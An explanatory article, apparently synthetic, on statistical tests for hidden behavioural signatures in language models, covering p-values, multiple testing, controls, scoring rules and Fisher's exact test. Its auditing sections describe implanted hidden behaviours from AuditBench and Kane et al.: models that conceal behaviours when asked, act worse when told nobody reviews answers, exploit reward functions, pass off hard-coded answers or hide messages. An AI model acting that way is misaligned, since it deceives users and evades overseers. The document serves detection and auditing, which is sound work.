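# Statistical tests for a hidden behavioural signature in a language model's outputs

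## What a hidden signature is and what a test can say about it

A language model writes by drawing one word fragment after another from a list of probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If one model uses an emoji in 30% of its answers and a comparable model does so in 10%, a reader could hardly tell from a single answer which model wrote it, because both write some answers with emojis and some without. A behavioural signature is a systematic shift of this kind in how often a model shows certain features, visible only over many outputs. The features are usually style features, meaning properties of a response that a fixed rule can score, such as "contains an emoji". A statistical test measures how easily chance alone could produce the difference in frequency.

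Signatures can arise without anyone intending them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward signal favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. The habit would therefore have been much harder to find by counting words in conversations without that personality.

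The emoji example shows why numbers help. Suppose someone must guess, from one answer, whether it came from the 10% model or the 30% model, each being equally likely. The best rule is to name the 30% model whenever an emoji appears, and it is right 60% of the time, barely better than a coin. With 200 answers, the expected counts are 20 emojis and 60. Chance typically moves these counts by about four for the 10% model and six or seven for the 30% model. A cut-off at 40 then mislabels the 10% model less than once in 10,000 attempts and the 30% model less than once in 1,000. The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random scatter grows only with its square root. (All this assumes that the answers are independent of one another and that the rates hold steady.)

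### Three situations

A document owner who suspects that a developer will train on their collection without permission can plant a fingerprint in it beforehand. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), for example, ties a rare marker in the documents to a stylistic habit, such as a short run of emojis. The owner can later look for the habit in the finished model.

An auditor looks for behaviour that a model does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising this. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours and was trained further so that it seldom discloses the behaviour when asked directly. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary responses, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may appear only when a conversation touches on a relevant subject.

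A user who pays for a model through an API, an interface through which a program sends prompts and receives answers, may want to know whether the provider is still serving the same model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save money by quietly serving a cheaper model under the advertised name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a given model) every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at several providers, including nine across one provider's 14 endpoints and eleven across another's 71. These counts cover all kinds of change, including innocent ones.

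For the statistics, these people differ mainly in what they know before they start. The owner designed the fingerprint, so the owner can name the feature and the prompts in advance and run one test. The auditor has to search for a feature to test. In *AuditBench*, an automated investigator, itself a language model, does this by questioning the target and then submitting ten guesses. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools. Ten guesses are a sensible allowance for a search, but each is only a candidate that someone still has to test. The user is somewhere in between, knowing to compare the model's earlier outputs with its current ones but not which feature a change would affect.

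Searching for a signature and testing for it on the same answers can be misleading. The goblin count began when a safety researcher came across a few goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. A few chance sightings could not produce a 175% rise across all ChatGPT traffic, but they could in a set of 40 answers. Suppose an auditor reads 40 answers, notices an odd word in five of those from one group, and then tests that word on the same 40 answers. The auditor picked the word because it looked uneven, so the test will tend to give an impressive result whether or not there is a signature.

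### Null hypothesis, p-value, false-positive rate and power

Suppose an auditor knows that an unaltered model puts an emoji in 10% of its answers to a certain kind of prompt. She collects 20 answers to such prompts from a suspect model, and six contain an emoji. An unaltered model would average two.

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, that the signature is absent, stated as a property of the data. In this example, it is that each answer contains an emoji with probability 0.10, independently of the others. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Six of the 20 answers contained an emoji, so the p-value is the probability of six or more such answers, which is 0.011. It would have been 0.043 for five answers and 0.133 for four.

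The auditor turns a p-value into a decision by choosing a threshold, conventionally 0.05, before she looks at the data. She reports a signature if the p-value is at or below the threshold, which in this example means five or more emojis. The false-positive rate is how often she would report a signature when there is none. Here it is 0.043, slightly below 0.05 because the number of emojis must be whole. Power is how often she would report a signature that is there, and it depends on how strong the signature is.

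| Report a signature at | False-positive rate | Power if the true rate is 30% | Power if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more emojis in 20 | 0.133 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 5 or more | 0.043 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 6 or more | 0.011 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 7 or more | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more signatures, and with 20 answers it misses many more. At the conventional threshold, the auditor misses a rise in the emoji rate from 10% to 30% about one time in four, and a rise from 10% to 15% more than four times in five. She can reduce both kinds of error at once only by collecting more answers or by testing a feature that the signature changes more. In practice, she will seldom know the 10% exactly and will have to estimate it from control prompts, which requires a different calculation.

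The meaning of a rejection depends on how the investigator states the null hypothesis. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same at two dates. For Chauvin and colleagues, it is that two interfaces give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. New software on the provider's graphics cards can change the outputs without changing any parameter, and Chauvin and colleagues count this as a change because they do not try to distinguish causes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise treats a compressed model, a retrained one, an injected prompt and a wholesale replacement as departures from the same null hypothesis. Rejecting it tells a user that the outputs differ, but does not establish that anyone cheated.

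Exact equality may be the wrong thing to test. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *API-TAIL* that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways. Given enough data, a strict test of equality would flag some of these providers, and it would be correct that their outputs are not exactly equal. *API-TAIL* instead uses a null hypothesis that covers a range of acceptable behaviour, and its audit stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 plain honest endpoints tested.

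### What a p-value does not mean

The auditor's p-value of 0.011 is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true and the model has no signature. The most common misreading is that there is a 1.1% chance that the model has no signature. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that hypothesis. The American Statistical Association's official position, set out in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is that a p-value is a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation and "is not a statement about the explanation itself."

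Comparing a model with itself shows why a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 97% chance that the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues compared each of their original models with itself 1,000 times to learn how much their measure varies when nothing has changed. By the definition of a p-value, about 50 comparisons in a run like that will give a p-value below 0.05, even though the null hypothesis is true in all 1,000. A comparison with p = 0.03 would be one of these, and the chance that the model had changed would be zero.

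A significance threshold of 0.05 means that, over many uses on models with no signature, the test would report one 5% of the time. It does not mean that each reported signature has a 5% chance of being a mistake. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if the null hypothesis is true, rejecting it has a 100% chance of being an error. Calculating the probability that a particular model has a signature also requires knowing how common signatures are among the models tested, which a p-value does not provide.

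It is easy, even in print, to mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, write that their test "will assign a probability that" the null hypothesis holds. Their procedure is sound despite this wording, since it simply rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misunderstandings in every group. In one study, 80% of the instructors who taught research methods endorsed at least one of six false statements about a significant result. The reviewers also found that some questionnaires were unclear or even marked a wrong answer as correct, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

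A large p-value does not show that a model has no signature. If the usual rate of emojis is 10% and 4 of 20 answers contain one, then p = 0.133, which is above the threshold. Yet 4 in 20 is twice the usual rate, and the data fit a true rate of 20% better than 10%. With power this low, a result above the threshold mostly shows that 20 answers were too few to tell whether there is a signature.

As Greenland and colleagues stress, a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation together, and a small one does not show which assumption failed. Changing the threshold does not remove this limit. The emoji count could be high because the model carries a signature, because the auditor's prompts happened to ask for birthday greetings, or because the 20 answers were near-copies of one another and amounted to far fewer than 20 separate observations. The auditor needs to guard against the last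 two explanations when designing the study, before running any test.

### Many tests, one false alarm

An auditor who does not know which feature to look for will tend to score many. Suppose she tests 20 independent features at the 0.05 level on a model with no signature. Each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false positive, so the probability that all 20 avoid one is 0.95^20 = 0.36, and the probability of at least one false positive is 0.64. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a note in the *British Medical Journal*, points out that a significant result is then more likely than not, and that the expected number of spurious ones is one.

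The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For independent tests at the 0.05 level, it rises to 0.23 with five tests and 0.40 with ten. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* works through the ten-test example.

In 1980, Lee and colleagues took the records of 1,073 heart patients, split them at random into two "treatment" groups that had received no different treatment, and analysed them like a real trial. Survival did not differ significantly between the two groups overall. But when the researchers divided the patients by the number of diseased vessels and by how the heart contracted, they found a significant difference among the most severely ill. Bland (2004), in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, counts six such subgroups, which puts the chance of at least one false positive at about 26%. The researchers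 could easily have explained the difference by saying that the better treatment helped most where the illness was worst. An auditor who finds that a model overuses semicolons only in answers about cooking could just as easily think of a reason, even if the pattern arose by chance.

Style features are rarely independent. An answer full of emojis probably also has exclamation marks, and when features are correlated, their false positives tend to occur together. The family-wise error rate is then usually lower than the formula for independent tests gives. If 20 features always coincide, the rate is 0.05, because the auditor has in effect run one test. However, correlation does not change the expected number of false positives. A user who ran one test an hour at the 0.05 level for four months, about 2,900 tests, should expect about 140 false alarms from an endpoint that never changed.

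Readers can judge the result only if the auditor reports how many features she tested. A lone p = 0.03 for semicolons is much weaker evidence after 20 tests than after one. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed. With the full list, a reader can correct the smallest p-value for the number of tests, or combine all the p-values into one so that several weak differences count together.

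## Choosing the prompts, the controls and the style features

The choices an auditor makes before collecting any answers determine much of what a small p-value can mean. Suppose she suspects that a model changes its style whenever a prompt contains a certain unusual phrase. She writes 40 ordinary requests and adds the phrase to 20 of them, chosen at random. Those 20 are her trigger prompts, and the rest are her control prompts. She sends each prompt once, to the same model with the same settings, and records whether each answer contains an emoji, an exclamation mark, a bulleted list or an em dash, and whether it ends with a question. For each of these five style features, the null hypothesis is that the phrase does not affect how often the feature appears.

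### The same model with and without the trigger

Because the auditor chose at random which requests carry the phrase, any difference in topic or difficulty between the two groups of prompts is due to chance, and the p-value already accounts for it. If she rejects the null hypothesis, she has evidence that adding the phrase changes this model's style. She does not yet know whether anyone planted the reaction, because almost any model might use more emojis after the phrase "happy birthday".

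To check that a suspect model isn't just responding to the ordinary meaning of a clause in its prompt, an auditor needs a second model for comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each trigger prompt had a counterpart that differed in a single clause, such as "Interactions reach the user unfiltered" versus "All interactions are audited for safety before delivery." The researchers also trained a control for each model on the same user prompts, but with well-behaved answers throughout. If the suspect model changes with the clause and the control does not, the ordinary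 meaning of the clause cannot explain the change. An auditor who cannot train a control can send the same prompts to several other models and see whether the clause affects them as much.

The comparison is weaker if she collects existing prompts instead of assigning the phrase at random. Her 20 prompts with the phrase might be mostly party invitations, and the 20 without it mostly tax questions. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, analysed nearly 468,000 texts by people and 11 models and found that genre (such as recipe, news story or poem) affected style more than the writer's identity did.

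Small differences in prompt wording can also change a model's style. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays, with and without an added request for flowing prose and no markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold type). The request did not mention dashes, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words. If only the control prompts contained such a request, an auditor could easily mistake its effect for a signature. The auditor can avoid differences in topic by sending every request in both a test and a control version, but then needs a statistical test for matched pairs.

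### The suspect model against its own base

A document owner who suspects a developer of training on their collection might instead compare the finished model with its base, the version before that training. Rejecting the null hypothesis would show that something changed, but almost any training changes a model's outputs. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, adapted two models to mathematics problems and found that a classifier could tell the adapted versions from the originals by their answers. Freeburg ran Llama 3.1 8B, which had no planted signature, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw version produced four em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown in about 8,200 words, and the assistant produced no em dashes and five pieces of markdown in about 9,200.

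A base model and its chat version may need different prompts. In the texts that Rallapalli and colleagues analysed, chat models received an instruction ("Write the abstract for..."), while the other models received the opening of a document to continue. A difference between the outputs of a base model and its chat version can therefore come from the prompt as well as the training. The cleanest control is another copy of the base model given all the same training except the suspicious part. Developers can make this copy, but outsiders rarely can.

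A badly chosen base can also hide a real trace. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public models in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, all descended from versions trained on the answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1. One existing method tests for such training by measuring how the probabilities a model gives to text have shifted since an earlier version. On mathematics prompts, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source for all twelve models when the earlier version was the true base. It succeeded for only three when the earlier version was a parent that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, because both sides of the comparison carried the trace. The choice of prompts mattered as much. With the true base but conversational prompts, the method identified the source for none of the twelve models on one set of prompts and four on another.

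### The suspect model against unrelated models

An auditor who compares her suspect model with an unrelated one and rejects the null hypothesis has learned only that the two models write differently, which she could have assumed. When Modarres and colleagues took one model from each of eight families, a classifier identified which model wrote a single answer 81% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy was still 67% after they removed the formatting, punctuation, capitals, and opening and closing words. Pairs of models within the Llama family were harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

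Em dash rates, given here per 1,000 words, show how large these natural differences can be. Each of the twelve models Freeburg tested wrote about 10,000 words per condition, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about 3,100.

| Model | Plain request for an essay | Prose only, no markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
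| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The exact figures are noisy. A further run of the plain request gave 11.51 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4. But noise of that size would not close the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama, and a test on a few dozen long answers would easily reject equality between them.

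Human writing is no more reliable as a baseline. Freeburg counted between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words in eight published essays, a range that covers most of the models. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reports that the small model OLMo-1B-Instruct used markdown headings at 209,675% of their frequency in human text. That human text was a sample of Dolma, the OLMo models' training collection, in which the counting rule matched almost no headings. Headings are about 800 times as frequent in Mahapatra's other human sample, from the Pile collection, so the same output would be at roughly 260% of the frequency there.

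Several unrelated models are more useful than one, because they let the auditor see how much models vary when nobody has planted anything. The null hypothesis is then that the suspect is an ordinary member of the group. Suppose the auditor had named GPT-4.1 as her suspect before seeing the table. If each of the twelve models were equally likely to have the highest rate, GPT-4.1 would rank first with probability 1/12, or 0.083. Collecting more essays would not lower that probability, because a suspect cannot rank higher than first. She would need at least 19 other models to reach 0.05.

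Jang and colleagues apply the same idea to measuring similarity. Some models write so generically that almost every suspect looks close to them. The method therefore compares a suspect's distance from a candidate source with that candidate's distances from the other candidates. With this correction, it identified the documented source of all twelve descendants on all four sets of prompts.

The way an auditor gathers texts can itself create a difference between them. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, assembled 1,882 Russian documents, some from archives of human writing and some generated by models. A classifier given only each document's source separated the human texts from the machine ones essentially perfectly. Auditors run the same risk if they take one model's answers from a website and another's through an API, so they should collect both the same way.

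### Answer length and decoding settings

A difference in answer length can look like a signature in any of these comparisons. Suppose two models both write four em dashes per 1,000 words, scattered at random, but one gives 100-word answers and the other gives 300-word answers. An answer from the first model contains at least one em dash with probability 0.33, and an answer from the second with probability 0.70. An auditor who scores whether each answer contains an em dash would find a large difference between the models, even though they use dashes at the same rate.

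Dividing a feature's count by the number of words only partly corrects for answer length. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words instead of 1,000, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6's to 12.91, though the longer essays covered only three topics, which may account for part of the rise. The auditor can ask for answers of a fixed length or score only the first 100 words, but the second option loses the feature "ends with a question". If the trigger phrase makes answers longer, the extra emojis are a real effect of the phrase, but "writes longer answers" may describe the signature better. She should record length alongside the other features so that she can check for this.

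Decoding settings govern how a program picks each next word fragment from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely fragments a better chance of being picked. Rallapalli and colleagues found that within a genre the choice of model usually affected style more than these settings did, but for GPT-2, MPT and Mistral the settings sometimes had a noticeable effect. Freeburg used every provider's default settings, so some of the gaps in the table may come from the defaults. An auditor should fix the temperature, the system prompt and the maximum length where possible, and record any she cannot fix. The maximum length matters because it can cut off longer answers and remove their closing questions.

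### Scoring rules

Mahapatra used a pattern-matching program to score 24 features: five kinds of punctuation, ten words and phrases such as "delve into" and "robust", three sentence openings, three kinds of layout, and three groups of words that mark hedging, apology or formality. The program ignored capitalization, matched only whole words, and counted a numbered list only if the numbers ascended. Rallapalli and colleagues used a larger set of 67 grammatical features, which the linguist Douglas Biber devised for comparing kinds of text.

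Strict rules like these miss some cases. If a rule misses a fifth of all lists, the test loses some power, but false positives do not increase as long as the rule misses the same share in both groups. Adjusting the rule after seeing the results can produce false positives, because the auditor can always find a reason to count a borderline answer in the trigger group.

The rule also has to cover how the text is cleaned. Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from a set of documents and left the rest of the text unchanged. This moved the boundary between headings and ordinary prose, which altered the formatting counts and changed confident verdicts of "machine" to "human".

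Pattern-matching programs cannot detect some features, such as flattery, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge rate how strongly each response showed the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10, and counted the behaviour as present at ratings of 5 or more. Judges can make mistakes. Kane and colleagues found that their judge sometimes left out part of the scoring formula, so they recalculated the scores from its counts. They excluded 53 of the 30,240 answers because the judge could not score them, but in another experiment they kept unclear answers and treated them as negative. Either choice is reasonable if the auditor makes it beforehand. The auditor should also hide the prompt's trigger phrase from the judge, which might otherwise rate an answer according to the group it came from.

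The choice of measure can reverse a result. Kirichenko changed only the wording of a task, kept the model the same, and used four measures of how machine-like the texts were. Three scores fell and the fourth, from a judge model, rose. An auditor who chose a measure after seeing the scores could have reported a change in either direction.

She must also decide between yes/no scores and counts. A yes/no score is robust, since an answer with 30 emojis counts the same as an answer with one. But when the answers are long, it can hide most of the difference between two models. If dashes were scattered at random at the rates in the table, nearly every 1,000-word essay from GPT-4.1 would contain an em dash, as would 76% of those from GPT-5.4. In 100-word answers, the figures would be 65% and 13%. For long answers, she could count the dashes or score whether there are at least five, provided she sets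 that threshold in advance.

Comparing average counts can miss differences in spread. In the study by Rallapalli and colleagues, the most useful single feature for telling people from models was the ratio of different words to total words. Models and people had about the same average ratio, but the human scores were clustered much more tightly around it.

Long lists of features include some that contribute nothing. In Mahapatra's data, for example, no model ever began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". A feature that never appears cannot reveal a signature, but it still adds to the number of tests the auditor has to correct for.

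Other features nearly duplicate one another, such as bulleted and numbered lists, which often appear in the same answers. Rallapalli and colleagues found that six or seven combinations of their 67 features usually captured 95% of the variation between writers within a genre. This somewhat overstates the overlap, because they compared the averages of only 12 writers, which can vary in at most 11 independent ways. Still, if two features nearly always occur together, an auditor would do better to keep one or merge them into a single rule. Correlated features cause more trouble when she combines p-values than when she looks only at the smallest.

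### Discovery data and confirmation data

An auditor who finds a feature by reading one set of answers (the discovery data) has to test it on answers she has not read (the confirmation data). Before she looks at the confirmation data, she writes down the feature, the scoring rule, the expected direction, the kind of prompt and the threshold.

Because the final test uses fresh data, its false-positive rate does not depend on how much she explored. If there is no signature, but one of 24 features looks significant in the discovery data by luck and she takes it forward, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the final test. If she takes three features forward, she has to correct for three tests. A real difference will usually be smaller in the fresh data, because she picked the feature partly for its luck in the discovery data. She should therefore make the confirmation sample large enough to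 detect a smaller difference.

Style features found with one set of prompts should be tested on new prompts, because new answers to the old prompts can repeat patterns that the prompts themselves caused. If a discovery prompt asked for a birthday greeting, new answers to it will contain emojis too. Modarres and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their data by prompt, so that all the answers to a given prompt fell on the same side. Rallapalli and colleagues split their texts three ways, using 60% to fit their classifier, 20% to tune it and 20% for the final measurement.

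Instead of splitting the answers into a discovery half and a test half, an auditor can test every feature on all the answers and correct for the number of features. Suppose she has 40 answers and 24 features, each with a known usual rate of 10%, and the signature raises one feature's rate to 30%. If she had named that feature in advance, her power with all 40 answers would be 0.94. If she uses 20 answers for discovery, her power on the other 20 is 0.76, provided she picked the right feature. If she tests all 24 features on all 40 answers and divides her significance threshold by 24, her power is 0.69. Splitting is therefore better here only if she picks the right feature from the discovery half more than about 90% of the time.

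A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the auditor can list every feature she tried. If she reads 40 answers and notices unusually many sailing metaphors, she has in effect also checked for hundreds of other oddities that did not appear, and no one can count them. A feature found this way can only be properly tested on new answers. These are usually easy to get, because she can ask the model again, as long as the provider has not changed it since.

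Researchers often register a dated plan, because anyone can claim afterwards to have chosen a feature in advance. Kirichenko fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before computing any scores, and published later changes with dates and reasons. He disclosed that he had seen the result from his first measure before he specified the other three, which he had not yet run, so readers can take this into account.

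### How often the prompts evoke the behaviour

Even a careful test will find nothing if none of the prompts triggers the behaviour. Suppose 1% of prompts of a certain kind trigger it. An auditor who draws 200 such prompts at random has a 0.99^200 ≈ 13% chance of missing it entirely, and she needs 299 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

Evoking the behaviour once or twice is seldom enough to detect it. Suppose the behaviour is adding an emoji, and the model does this in 10% of its other answers. If two of 200 prompts evoke the behaviour, a tester would expect 21.8 answers with emojis instead of 20, a difference well within the standard deviation of about four. If the model otherwise never showed the behaviour, the tester could at least follow up the two cases with better prompts.

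Sending the same prompts many times does not improve coverage. Mahapatra obtained 1,000 answers from each model by cycling through 15 essay questions. That gives precise rates for those questions, but if 1% of questions evoke a behaviour, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 will.

A test is more likely to detect a hidden behaviour when its prompts are based on a good guess about the trigger. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models, all built on Qwen3-14B, with prompts written to bring out each one's hidden behaviour. They set two criteria in advance for including a model in their main experiment. The model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its answers, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and plain Qwen3-14B's had to exceed 20 percentage points.

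Seven models met both criteria: those that opposed AI regulation, protected animals, praised Anthropic researchers, invented citations, encouraged emotional attachment, defended the dignity of objects, and passed off hard-coded answers as working programs. If a model shows its behaviour in more than half of its answers, the chance of seeing no case in 20 independent answers is less than one in a million. Six models fell short even though the experimenters knew what they were looking for. Their behaviours were flattery, self-promotion, deferring to mistaken users, a secret loyalty to Russian interests, exploiting reward functions, and hiding messages in synthetic data. A model could fail because it seldom showed the behaviour or because plain Qwen3-14B showed it nearly as often, as may be the case with flattery, which is common.

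An auditor without a good guess about the hidden behaviour does better to vary the kind of prompt than to send more of one kind. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, a tool that probes a model with a standard set of scenarios. In 41 of 64 runs, the investigator identified the model that defers to users, up from 17 with ordinary chat alone. But it identified the animal-welfare model in only 37 runs, down from 60. Some behaviours, such as Gemma 3 27B's expressions of apparent distress, appear only after several turns of conversation, so no number of single questions would reveal them.

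Kane and colleagues propose a way to look for a behaviour without finding its trigger. They briefly train a small fraction of the model's parameters on examples of the behaviour and measure how quickly the model learns it. Their own test prompts never led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it had not, although a large automated search had found prompts that did. After training on 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training, compared with 0% for two behaviours that the search had not found. The method requires examples of the behaviour and the ability to retrain the model, and Kane and colleagues have not established its false positive and false negative rates.

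## Testing one style feature with Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test compares the trigger answers with the control answers directly, so an auditor can use it without knowing how often an unaltered model shows the feature.

Suppose the auditor with 20 trigger prompts and 20 control prompts changed her list of five style features before collecting any answers. She kept the emoji and the closing question but replaced the other three with a numbered list, a semicolon, and a closing summary phrase such as "In short". She made the change partly because exclamation marks often accompany emojis. She expected the trigger phrase to make all five features more common, and wrote this down in advance. Nine of the trigger answers and two of the control answers contained an emoji.

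| | Emoji | No emoji | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger answers | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Control answers | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

### Working out the p-value

Suppose for now that, under the null hypothesis, every answer contains an emoji with the same unknown probability r. The probability that *a* trigger answers and *b* control answers contain an emoji is then

C(20, a) × C(20, b) × r^(a + b) × (1 − r)^(40 − a − b)

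where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The auditor found 11 answers with emojis in total. However those 11 divide between the groups, the part of the formula that contains r is the same, r^11 × (1 − r)^29. If she compares only these divisions with one another, r cancels. The probability that *a* of the 11 are trigger answers is

P(a) = C(20, a) × C(20, 11 − a) / C(40, 11)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes dealing cards. If a dealer shuffles 40 cards, 11 of them red, and deals 20, P(a) is the probability that *a* of the 20 are red.

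The calculation holds the table's margins, which are its row and column totals, fixed. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) derived the test this way from data on the twins of convicted criminals. Ten of 13 identical twins also had convictions, compared with two of 17 fraternal twins. With these totals fixed, 13 tables are possible. If the chance of conviction were the same for both kinds of twin, a difference at least this large would arise in 3,095 cases out of 6,653,325, or about once in 2,150.

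The auditor's p-value likewise adds up the observed division and the more lopsided ones.

| Emojis in trigger and control answers | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | C(20, 9) × C(20, 2) = 167,960 × 190 = 31,912,400 | 0.01380 |
| 10 and 1 | C(20, 10) × C(20, 1) = 184,756 × 20 = 3,695,120 | 0.00160 |
| 11 and 0 | C(20, 11) × C(20, 0) = 167,960 × 1 = 167,960 | 0.00007 |

The three terms come to 35,775,480 ways out of C(40, 11) = 2,311,801,440, so p = 0.0155.

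The p-value also includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed. Fisher (1956) explains why in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, with a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She tastes eight cups, knowing that four are of each kind, and picks the four she thinks had the milk first. There are 70 possible choices, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right. The chance of getting exactly three right is 16/70, but the p-value for three right also counts the perfect score, so it is 17/70, or 0.24. The perfect score is included because three right, however rare, would be unimpressive if guessers often got all four.

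The p-value is larger because the auditor doesn't know the usual rate. If she knew that the model uses an emoji in exactly 10% of its answers without the phrase, 9 out of 20 would give a p-value of about 0.00006. But 2 out of 20 is only weak evidence that the rate is 10%, because that result would not be surprising if the rate were 25%.

### The five p-values

The same calculation for the other features gives the following results.

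| Style feature | Trigger answers (of 20) | Control answers (of 20) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 9 | 2 | 0.0155 |
| Closing question | 8 | 3 | 0.078 |
| Numbered list | 10 | 5 | 0.095 |
| Semicolon | 6 | 2 | 0.118 |
| Closing summary phrase | 5 | 5 | 0.642 |

The closing question and the numbered list both show a gap of five answers, but the list has a higher p-value. Fifteen answers contain a list and only 11 end with a question, and a gap of five is more likely by chance when there are more cases to divide. The p-value for the summary phrase is 0.642 instead of 0.5 because it includes the full probability of the observed division, 0.28.

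Only the emoji falls below 0.05. Since the auditor tested five features, she still has to correct for that before reporting a signature.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

These p-values are one-sided because they count only divisions with at least as many cases among the trigger answers as observed. A one-sided test is legitimate if the auditor named the direction before seeing the data and would treat any difference in the other direction as no finding. The owner of a document collection who planted a habit of using emojis meets both conditions, because using fewer emojis than usual would not suggest that a model had learned the habit. A user checking whether a provider has swapped a model does not meet them, because the new model could use more emojis or fewer.

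An auditor who looks at the counts first and then tests in whichever direction they point doubles her false-positive rate.

A two-sided test counts differences in both directions. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, argues that the best two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one, which gives 0.031 for the emoji. Fay and Hunsberger (2019) point out in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* that the statistics programs R and SAS instead add up, by default, the probabilities of all divisions that are no more likely than the observed one. This also gives 0.031, because the distribution is symmetrical when the groups are of equal size.

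With unequal groups, the two definitions can give different p-values. Suppose 6 of 20 trigger answers and 3 of 40 control answers contain a semicolon. The one-sided p-value is 0.030, so doubling gives 0.061. The programs' method gives 0.049, because it adds only 0.018, the probability that all 9 semicolon answers are in the control group. No other split in that direction is unlikely enough to count.

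The programs' definition of the two-sided p-value can also give inconsistent results. Fay and Hunsberger compare 7 cases out of 262 with 30 out of 494. At the 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis that the odds are equal in the two groups (p = 0.04996), but not the hypothesis that they differ by 1% in either direction (p = 0.05005 and 0.05006). They recommend methods that allow the same amount of error on each side, since most investigators want to know which group has the higher rate, not only whether the rates differ. An auditor with unequal groups who wants a two-sided test would therefore do better to double the one-sided p-value than to use the program's two-sided one.

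### Why the test is conservative

If 11 of the 40 answers contain an emoji, the p-value can take only 12 values. It is 0.0155 if nine of those 11 are trigger answers and 0.078 if eight are. An auditor who uses a threshold of 0.05 will therefore report a signature only if at least nine are trigger answers, so her false-positive rate with 11 such answers is 0.0155. The rate would be 0.048 if 14 answers contained an emoji and 0.010 if nine did. If four or fewer did, she could not reach the threshold.

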